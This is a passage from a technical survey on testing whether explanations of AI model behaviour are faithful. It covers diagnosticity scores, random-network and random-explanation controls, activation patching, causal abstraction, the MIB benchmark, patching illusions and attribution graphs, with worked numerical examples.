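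Plunkett and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an improvement on planted mechanisms extends to ordinary ones. They invented 100 more characters facing new kinds of choice and did not train the models on these characters' preferences. The models therefore relied on preferences they already had, and the researchers estimated the weights from their choices as before. Training the models to report the planted weights correctly raised the correlation between reported and estimated weights on the new choices from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

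This is good evidence that the reports became more accurate beyond the planted cases, but the reason is less clear. A model's existing preferences about flats or cereals are probably close to most people's, so the model could report them fairly accurately by using common sense. It couldn't do this with the planted weights, because they were random. Comparing the reports with those of a different model, as Mayne and colleagues did for self-explanations, would help to show how much common sense contributed.

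## Testing the faithfulness tests themselves

Parcalabescu and Frank found that metrics meant to measure faithfulness can disagree widely, so researchers need evidence that a metric works before relying on its scores. The most direct check is to apply the metric to two explanations of the same output, one faithful and one not, and see whether the faithful one scores higher.

### Diagnosticity

Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a metric ranks correctly:

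diagnosticity = (1/|Z|) × Σ 1[F(u) > F(v)]

Here Z is the set of pairs, u is the faithful explanation in a pair, v is the unfaithful one, and F is the metric. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A metric that scores u above v in 640 of 1,000 pairs has a diagnosticity of 0.64. Even perfect diagnosticity wouldn't make an individual score meaningful. A metric could rank every pair correctly while its scores varied so much between questions that no single cut-off separated faithful from unfaithful explanations.

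Chan and colleagues introduced the measure for attributions in 2022, using random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Random words aren't an explanation, so for prose, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit the facts stored in a model so that two copies give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one copy might be edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "She is a researcher" fits that answer equally well in both cases, but it is faithful only for the first copy.

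They did this for four tasks:

- **Fact-checking** uses yes/no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy** uses questions such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". A model could answer "France" because both cities are capitals, or only because each city is in its country. The edit moves a capital elsewhere, which leaves only the weaker reason.
- **Object counting** asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. After an edit that turns countertops into fruit and grapes into furniture, the answer is still two.
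- **Multi-hop reasoning** uses questions that need several facts, such as whether the original James Bond actor was born near the Washington Monument. The edits move Sean Connery's birthplace to India or Germany.

In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava made each edit by stating the new fact in the prompt, and they supplied the explanations themselves. They tested seven metrics: one mention test (counterfactual edits), one prediction test (simulatability), four chain-of-thought tests and CC-SHAP. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are small by today's standards. CC-SHAP appears twice in the results because it works on explanations written before or after the answer. The counterfactual edits test scored zero for both models on all four tasks, so it has no row in the table. Each cell gives diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma:

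| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
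| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP (before the answer) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all the metrics often fail to beat a random baseline of 0.5.

### Ties and failed edits

That baseline is wrong for two of the metrics. The formula counts a pair only if F(u) is strictly greater than F(v), so ties count against the metric. Ties are common when a metric returns only pass or fail. If such a metric passed each explanation at random with probability p, its diagnosticity would be p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 and is about 0.02 when p is 0.98.

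The counterfactual edits test inserts a random word and checks whether the explanation mentions it. It could hardly have scored above zero here, because the explanations existed before the insertion and presumably neither one in a pair mentions the new word. Both therefore pass if the answer stays the same and fail if it changes. Simulatability has a similar problem. It subtracts the predictor's accuracy without an explanation, which is the same for both members of a pair, so their scores can differ only by a pass or fail.

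Counting each tie as half a success would restore 0.5 as the chance level. Suppose a pass/fail metric ties on 960 of 1,000 pairs, scores the faithful explanation higher in 30 and scores the unfaithful one higher in 10. Its diagnosticity is 0.03 by the published formula and 0.51 with half-credit for ties, though it ranks three-quarters of the untied pairs correctly. Under the published formula, a score of 0.000 could mean that a metric tied on every pair or that it ranked them all the wrong way round.

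Ties also exaggerate the paper's finding that graded metrics are more diagnostic than pass/fail ones. The filler-token test replaces the chain of thought with dots. When Zaman and Srivastava graded it by the change in the answer's probability, its score for Qwen on object counting rose from 0.047 to 0.432. But a metric that rarely ties would score higher than 0.432 by chance.

The pairs may also be mislabelled, because if an edit fails, the explanation labelled unfaithful may be the true one. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared the perplexity of the two explanations, which is lower for text that a model assigns a higher probability. The faithful explanation should have lower perplexity under the edited model. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts. The highest score in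 the table, 0.939 for CC-SHAP on Gemma, is for the analogy task, so it may count wrong choices as correct. The perplexity check isn't conclusive either, since a sentence as common as "The capital of France is Paris" might have low perplexity whatever the model's reasoning.

### What survives

The best evidence comes from fact-checking, where the edits seem to have worked. The filler-token test scored 0.824 on Qwen and 0.280 on Gemma, so it usually rated the faithful explanation higher on Qwen and the unfaithful one higher on Gemma. One possible reason is that the edited fact stays in the prompt. Replacing a faithful explanation with dots may therefore hardly change the answer, and the test counts a small change as a sign of unfaithfulness.

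The high score on Qwen also fell when Zaman and Srivastava changed the set-up. It was 0.459 when they edited the weights with MEMIT instead of editing the prompt, 0.475 when the model wrote its own explanations, and 0.299 on the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the fact-checking scores under the two editing methods and take this to mean that the choice of method matters little. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the two pass/fail metrics, which scored close to zero under both methods. Without them, the correlation between the published scores is about −0.37, although six scores are too few to estimate it reliably.

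Only paraphrasing and CC-SHAP scored above 0.5 on fact-checking in both models, and neither exceeded 0.6. Paraphrasing, which treats an explanation as faithful if rewording it doesn't change the answer, was significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight measurements, more than any other metric. It scored higher on object counting with larger versions of Qwen, reaching 0.936 at 72 billion parameters, but fell to 0.396 on analogies. A metric can therefore work well on one kind of question, but researchers would have to verify this for each kind. No metric was significantly above 0.5 on multi-hop questions in the main experiment, but with only 200 pairs the standard error is about 0.035, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

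### A decision tree as the answer key

Earlier work tested metrics designed for classifiers by applying them to models simple enough to read. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (explainable AI), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees, which reach an output by testing one pixel at a time. They trained a tree on 50,000 synthetic images to predict a number calculated from how many circles, squares and crosses each image contained. The pixels on the tree's path to its prediction served as the explanation. They then repeated the experiment with textured backgrounds instead of black ones.

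| Metric | Score expected for a perfect explanation | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. The scores don't fully support this, because the tree shows which pixels it tested but not how much each one mattered. The researchers weighted each pixel by how well its test had sorted the training images, whereas the metrics measure how much altering that pixel in one image changes the output. These two quantities can differ even if the list of pixels is right. Region Perturbation also depends on how far the output can fall, so a perfect explanation may not score 1.

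The effect of the background is harder to dismiss. Three of the four metrics gave much worse scores on textured images, where blacking out pixels creates images unlike any in the training data. This fits the long-standing worry that removal tests partly measure how a model responds to damaged inputs.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A negative control can test a method even when the correct explanation is unknown. The researcher applies the method to a system that can't contain the mechanism in question, so any explanation it produces is a false alarm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

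The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT. The researchers randomized the network's weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for internal activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. About five in 100 unrelated measurements would pass by chance, so correcting for the number of tests removes these false positives. In the paper's harder cases, the effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network.

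Adebayo and colleagues had already run a control of this kind on heat maps in 2018. They randomised the model's weights and found that some maps still looked plausible, so those maps can't be evidence of what the model learned.

Newer tools for reading a model's internal activity have a similar weakness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses this activity using thousands of units, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then writes a description of each unit, such as "active on words about rivers", and a test scores the description by whether it helps identify the tokens that activate the unit. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for trained and randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores were similar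 in many settings, but the randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low.

The likely reason is that simple units are easy to describe. A unit that responds only to the token "river" gets a good description and a high score, even if the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

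H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the unit's activity on token t. A unit that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract units. In the random models it stayed lower. The control therefore exposed a weakness in the usual score and led to a measurement that did separate the two kinds of network.

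However, a random network still transforms its inputs, and Heap and colleagues accept that a description of a unit that responds to "river" may be perfectly faithful to that transformation. A high score therefore does not show that the network has learned a mechanism.

The same control would work for generated text. A developer could randomise the weights of the clinic's chatbot, measure the probability of the original answer under the random weights, and run the attribution method again. If the sentence about the dose still ranked highest, its high rank in the real chatbot would be little evidence of what the chatbot had learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a control "a low bar", since a method can pass and still pick the wrong explanation of a trained network. The paper also suggests closer comparisons, such as randomising one part of the network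 or using a half-trained version.

### Random explanations of the same size

The explanation can also be random while the model stays intact. DeYoung and colleagues did this with a single random ranking in ERASER. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with 50 random sets containing the same number of tokens. They keep only the chosen tokens, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the model's original score remains:

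retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)) / (s(full input) − s(empty input))

In their example, a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.72 for only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 for an empty input. The two words keep 0.22 of the full text's 0.28 gain over the empty input, so retention is 0.79. If this beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the explanation's win rate is 92%. When the researchers replace the removed words with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them, retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

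They tested two attribution methods, attention and gradients, on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models generate text, but these tests used them only to classify texts. The texts were in English and six other languages, and the win rates here are for English. The result sometimes depended on whether text was removed by deletion or by replacement. For Llama 3.2 3B on the sentence-pair task, the win rate of attention was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Gradients scored about 83% both ways, so attention was slightly ahead with deletion but far behind with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves so little text.

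Switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both figures and treating them as informative bounds. But the true value might not lie between them, because both methods could err in the same direction.

With deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty describe these explanations as worse than random. But some were at 49%, which a random explanation could easily score. Half of the 18 were below 45%, and these are the most likely to be worse than chance, since the published confidence intervals extend up to about five points either side. Gradients produced the clearest failures. In one review, they ranked "a" above "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and scored worse than every random set.

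Random baselines also show how much of a raw score comes from the damage done by removing anything at all. Basu and Chakraborty applied the idea to steps in the chains of thought of larger models. On common-sense questions, removing the steps that one explanation picked out of a Llama 70B model's reasoning gave a high comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the win rate was only 19%, meaning that removing random steps usually did more damage. A fixed cut-off on comprehensiveness gave a different result from the win rate in 53 cases, and in 49 of them the explanation passed only on comprehensiveness.

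An explanation may pick adjacent words that form a readable phrase, while a random set with the same number of tokens is usually scattered. Part of the explanation's advantage over the random set could then come from leaving more natural text, and replacing tokens would not remove that difference.

### Raising the score without improving the explanation

A developer can also change the model to suit the metric. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this to text classifiers. They put a detector in front of the classifier, which works because a text with its important words removed is easy to recognise. The original classifier still handles intact texts. If the detector finds a text without the words that the explanation cites, the system sets its confidence in the original class to 0. If it finds only those words, the system sets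 that confidence to 1.

For "I like this movie. The acting is great", suppose the classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.7, and 0.4 without the cited words. Comprehensiveness is 0.3. With the detector it becomes 0.7, while the prediction and the explanation for the intact review stay the same. These were the results for film reviews:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Comprehensiveness with the detector |
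|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words with the detector scored higher than LIME without it. Adding the detector does create a different model, and the metric correctly measures how this model handles incomplete texts. But users submit complete texts, and they want to know what produced the answer to those.

EVAL-X, a metric built to resist a related trick, also failed. It trains a separate model on texts with random words hidden, then checks whether that model can recover the right label from the cited words alone. This should catch explanations that merely encode the prediction, for example by citing a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's prediction and cited the words in the review most typical of that class in the training data, so the cited words depended on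 nothing about the classifier except its prediction. With ten words, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to escape detection.

These experiments used classifiers and deliberate tricks, but a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model or its explanations to raise a faithfulness score could produce the same effect unintentionally. Random baselines may not reveal it, because a detector could learn to react only when the missing words are the ones the explanation cites. An evaluator can make such tuning harder by choosing how to alter the text only after receiving the model.

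## Tests that intervene inside the model

Someone with a model's weights can change an intermediate value partway through the computation and let it continue. This suits explanations that describe a mechanism, because they imply what would happen if specific states inside the network were different. For example, if the chatbot chose the word "unread" before it wrote "and half the letter lay", some internal state must have held that choice. Replacing that state with one that holds "instead" should produce a different line.

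### Copying a state from one run into another

The basic technique is activation patching. An activation is the value, usually a long list of numbers, that a component of the network produces for a particular input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe patching as three runs of the model:

1. Run it on the original prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that lacks the information of interest.
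3. Repeat one of these runs, but give one component the activation it had in the other.

An InterpBench sentence about Mary and John ends "John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The altered prompt might contain three other names. If the model stops answering "Mary" when a component's activation in the original run is replaced with the one from the altered run, the model needed what that component carried. If putting the component's original activation into the altered run makes the model answer "Mary", that activation is enough to restore the answer.

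Patching gives each component a value that it produces on some input, which avoids one weakness of removal tests. The combination of values can still be unusual, because the patched value comes from one prompt and the other values come from another. Redundancy also remains a problem, because patching only one of two components that carry the name may change nothing.

Patching a component affects every later component that reads its output. Researchers can narrow the test to one connection, so that only one later component receives the new value. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extends the test to claims about any number of complete paths from input to output.

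### What a state stands for

Patching can show that a state matters without showing what it represents. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, tests both. The researcher writes the claimed mechanism as a small program, matches each of its variables to a state in the network, makes the same swap in the program and the network, and checks whether their outputs agree. The training of the InterpBench models also used these paired swaps.

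Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone claims that it computes x + y first and stores the result in a state h. The network outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (4, 5, 6). A researcher copies h from the second run, where x + y is 9, into the first. If the claim is true, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, h has no effect and the claim is wrong.

An output of 12 is only weak support for the claim that h holds x + y, because two other claims predict the same output. If h held y + z, it would bring 11 from the second run, and the network would add x = 1 to get 12. If h held x + z, it would bring 10, and the network would add y = 2 to get 12. The three claims agree because every number in the second input is 3 higher than in the first. A better second input is (3, 6, 10), for which the predicted output is 12 if h holds x + y, 17 if it holds y +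 z, and 15 if it holds x + z.

Repeating the swap over many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs where network and program give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs)

If the network gives the predicted sum for 880 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 0.88. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn in *MIB* that careless sampling of pairs can leave out crucial cases, as would happen if every pair were like the first one.

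In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in which the researcher swaps activations in ways that should not change the output if the claim is right. In the adding network, the researcher replaces h with its value from another input where x + y is 3, such as (0, 3, 7), and the output for (1, 2, 3) should stay at 6. If h held y + z instead, the output would become 11. The researcher also replaces activations that are irrelevant according to the claim with values from random inputs, which can reveal that the claim left out something important.

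A rigorous version of causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. This is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). Still, *Input Swap Graphs* reports using causal scrubbing to check findings in models such as Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

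### How much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces

Many claims say only which components do a job. Circuit faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance on a task remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, meaning that they replace the other activations to remove the information in them. The best-known example is the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured

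faithfulness = (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, with only the circuit) / (the same difference in the full model)

A logit is the score a network gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. If the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model and 3.48 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 87%, the reported figure.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with changes that most readers would consider minor:

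| Choice in the original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole components | Ablate single connections | Higher |
| Replace activations with averages | Copy them from another prompt | Lower |
| Distinguish between token positions | Treat all positions alike | Lower |
| Average over about seven prompts per template | Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Average the differences, then take the percentage | Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

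Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matches the discoverers' description of the circuit, with individual connections and specific token positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The last row of the table follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely in the real data, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit fails.

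The kind of ablation can change which circuit is correct. In Tracr's compiled letter-counting network, one connection carries each token's position to the averaging layer. Positions don't depend on the letters, so copying the connection's value from another text changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so the circuit must include the connection. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three scored perfectly when Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit that matched the kind of ablation used.

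Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name should set activations to zero, while one who takes that prediction for granted should replace them with their averages. Both choices are reasonable, but readers can't compare a score of 87% in one paper with 95% in another unless both papers used the same test.

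The result also depends on how strictly the test isolates the circuit. A looser test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that sends information within the circuit, including connections the circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, and that quite different circuits can pass the same test.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

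The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, known as MIB, fixes these choices so that methods compete on equal terms. Its tasks are the one about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. It defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model, C is the circuit, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and m is the difference in logits between the answers to the original and altered prompts. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. One of their two scores is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is perfect.

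The best method overall was the gradient-averaging version of edge attribution patching. It scored 0.03 (lower is better) on the names task in GPT-2 small and 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits. Circuits found by copying activations from altered prompts scored better than those found with average activations, but the benchmark also grades circuits by copying activations, so this comparison isn't neutral.

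Patching each connection exactly did worse than using the gradient approximation in three of the four tests where Mueller and colleagues could feasibly run it. On a model with a known circuit, exact patching scored 0.28, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect score. They used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may partly explain the worse results. It also measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

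The second part of the benchmark tests claims about what states represent. One claim is that a model answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose one question has options A to D and the right answer is D, the fourth option. Another has options P to S and the right answer is Q, the second option. Copying the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer "B", while copying the letter should make it answer "Q".

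Distributed alignment search (DAS) was usually the most accurate method. It learns which directions within an activation to swap by maximising interchange accuracy on training examples. For the position of the answer to easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 76% across layers, compared with 43% for swapping the whole activation. Selecting individual numbers from the activation scored 63%, and using features from sparse autoencoders scored 54%. In most other comparisons, the features also did no better than individual numbers from the activation.

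Addition gave the worst results. To test whether a model carries the one, Mueller and colleagues used pairs such as 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. The second sum has nothing to carry, so copying its carry value of 0 into the first should change 42 to 32. The methods averaged 29–33% in Gemma and 35–54% in Llama. About a quarter of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so swapping a state that has no effect would score about 25%. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't find.

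*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants made progress in finding circuits by combining several methods, and substantially improved the search for variables by using non-linear components. A more flexible search may find a variable that simpler methods miss, but it also has more ways to produce the right output without identifying how the model produces it.

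### Patches that activate an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this danger with a tiny network. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the first unit has no effect, the second is dormant, and the third alone determines the output.

For the inputs 1 and 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the outputs are 1 and 5. Suppose we copy from the second run into the first only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and 0 in the second, so this patch adds the average difference, 2, to both units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

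The patch produces exactly the output for an input of 5, but only because it pushes the dormant unit to a value it never takes in normal use. Copying both units completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1, so the patch's success doesn't show that this direction carries the input to the output.

The same thing can happen in a language model. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Makelov and colleagues found that patching along one direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference on the names task by 46.7%. Patching the layer's whole output raised the difference by 8%. Checking whether patched activations are unusually large wouldn't catch the problem, because patching along one direction never changes an activation more than patching all of it does.

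Makelov and colleagues propose splitting the direction into a readable part, which can affect later computation, and a part that can't. If patching along the readable part alone has a similar effect to patching along the whole direction, that is evidence against an illusion. They also check whether activations vary along the readable part on ordinary inputs, since they should vary little along a dormant pathway. In the tiny network, the readable part is the second unit, which is always 0, so patching it alone does nothing.

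Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as real also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, which supports caution about the word "illusion". A gap between the two patches is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle the matter alone. Still, a pathway that is dormant on every ordinary prompt can't explain the answer to one of them, even if it reveals something the network could do.

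### Attribution graphs and the model they describe

Layers and attention heads each perform many unrelated functions, so a circuit made of them is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers from features, which resemble the units of a sparse autoencoder. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure.

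To study one prompt, researchers add error terms to the replacement model that make up the difference between its values and the original model's. If an MLP layer's output in the original model includes a value of 5.0 and the features supply 4.2, the error term supplies 0.8. The researchers also fix the attention weights at their original values. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the original output, but because the error terms guarantee this, the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

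An attribution graph shows how tokens in the prompt influence features, and how those features influence one another and the output token. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote their first letters. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so a reader can't trace the computation back past them.

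Two scores measure how much the features explain. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt through features alone. Suppose a path has three steps, and each gets 80% of its input from the step before and 20% from an error term. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

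In one of their example graphs, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. That graph is still too large to read comfortably, so they remove the less influential nodes and count the removed nodes as errors too. For another prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues check it by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. This is good evidence for a separate last-digit path, but weaker evidence for the exact arithmetic.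 Separate paths might also explain why MIB found little sign of a carry variable, although it tested different models.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Across 20 prompts, the two had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

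Some of the successful checks were easy to pass. With attention fixed, changing a feature is almost certain to affect the features it feeds directly, so only indirect effects are a meaningful test of the graph. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

Holding attention fixed can also hide the most important step. When asked when World War II ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. MIB tests part of this missing step by swapping the answer's position, though these swaps don't show how the model finds the right answer either.

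Each feature also needs a description in words, and a successful intervention doesn't prove that the description is right. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found several mistakes. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken label fits 32 + 53. Nobody can list every possible request for medical advice, so a label like "request for medical advice" is harder to check. One alternative is a prediction test like the one Karvonen and colleagues used for tools that read internal activity.

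### From one token to a whole answer

Most of these tests score the next token, often by comparing only two candidates. Such a comparison can miss a large drop in the probability of both. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60 and "John" 0.03, and the circuit alone gives them 0.06 and 0.003. The logit difference is log 20, or about 3.0, in both cases, so faithfulness is 100% even though the circuit would rarely produce either name.

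In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) avoid this by looking for the part of the network that best reproduces the probabilities of all possible next tokens. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The full distribution is a better target, but it still covers only one step of generation.

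Circuit methods are hard to apply to outputs longer than one token, and even a two-digit number can be that long. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the circuit tests on arithmetic because those models write each digit as a separate token. An attribution graph explains only one token, so a 300-token reply would need 300 graphs and some way of combining them. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing search methods assume a circuit is the same at every token position. This is a poor assumption for a reply that states a dose in one sentence and reassures the patient in the next.

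An intervention can still test a claim about a whole answer if the researcher measures its effect on complete answers. The pharmacist could run the clinic's chatbot once with a leaflet that gives the dose as two tablets and once with a leaflet that gives it as four. She would copy the internal state that supposedly holds the dose from the second run into the first, generate 50 complete answers, and count how many recommend four tablets. She would also generate 50 answers from the first run without the swap, to measure how often the chatbot recommends four tablets by chance.

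She would also have to decide how long to keep the copied state in place. If she swaps it only before the first mention of the dose, later mentions may change only because the chatbot repeats its own words. The same kind of decision arises with image generators, which produce new activations at every denoising step. Swapping a state at the first step could change the layout of a street, while swapping it near the end might change only the texture of the snow.

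## When several explanations pass the same tests

Even if a circuit passes every intervention test a researcher runs, other circuits might pass the same tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A still gives the right output for every input when B is set to 0, and so does a circuit containing only B when A is set to 0. One researcher could therefore report that the information travels through A, and another that it travels through B.

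An explanation is non-unique if another, incompatible explanation passes the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow the statistical term "identifiable" for cases where only one explanation passes. They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

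Measurement noise can also make two searches return different circuits, but the results would stabilize with enough prompts. Redundancy, such as having two copies of X, is a property of the model that a correct explanation can report. Non-uniqueness depends on the tests, and in the example one more kind of test removes it. If X is 1 and the researcher sets only A to 0, the output stays at 1, although the A-only explanation predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out the B-only explanation. Only the explanation that includes both nodes remains, even though the network is as redundant as before. Non-uniqueness can also occur without redundancy. In the network that adds x, y and z, a poorly chosen pair of inputs left three possible meanings for a single state h.

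### Every explanation of a small network

To find out how many explanations pass, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways. The first finds a circuit and then works out which logical operation each neuron performs. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could carry it out, using interchange interventions to check. Explanations multiplied at each stage:

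| What can vary | What it had to pass | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Computes XOR perfectly by itself | 85 |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Each neuron's label fits its activations | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Interchange accuracy of 100% | Both of the two they tried |
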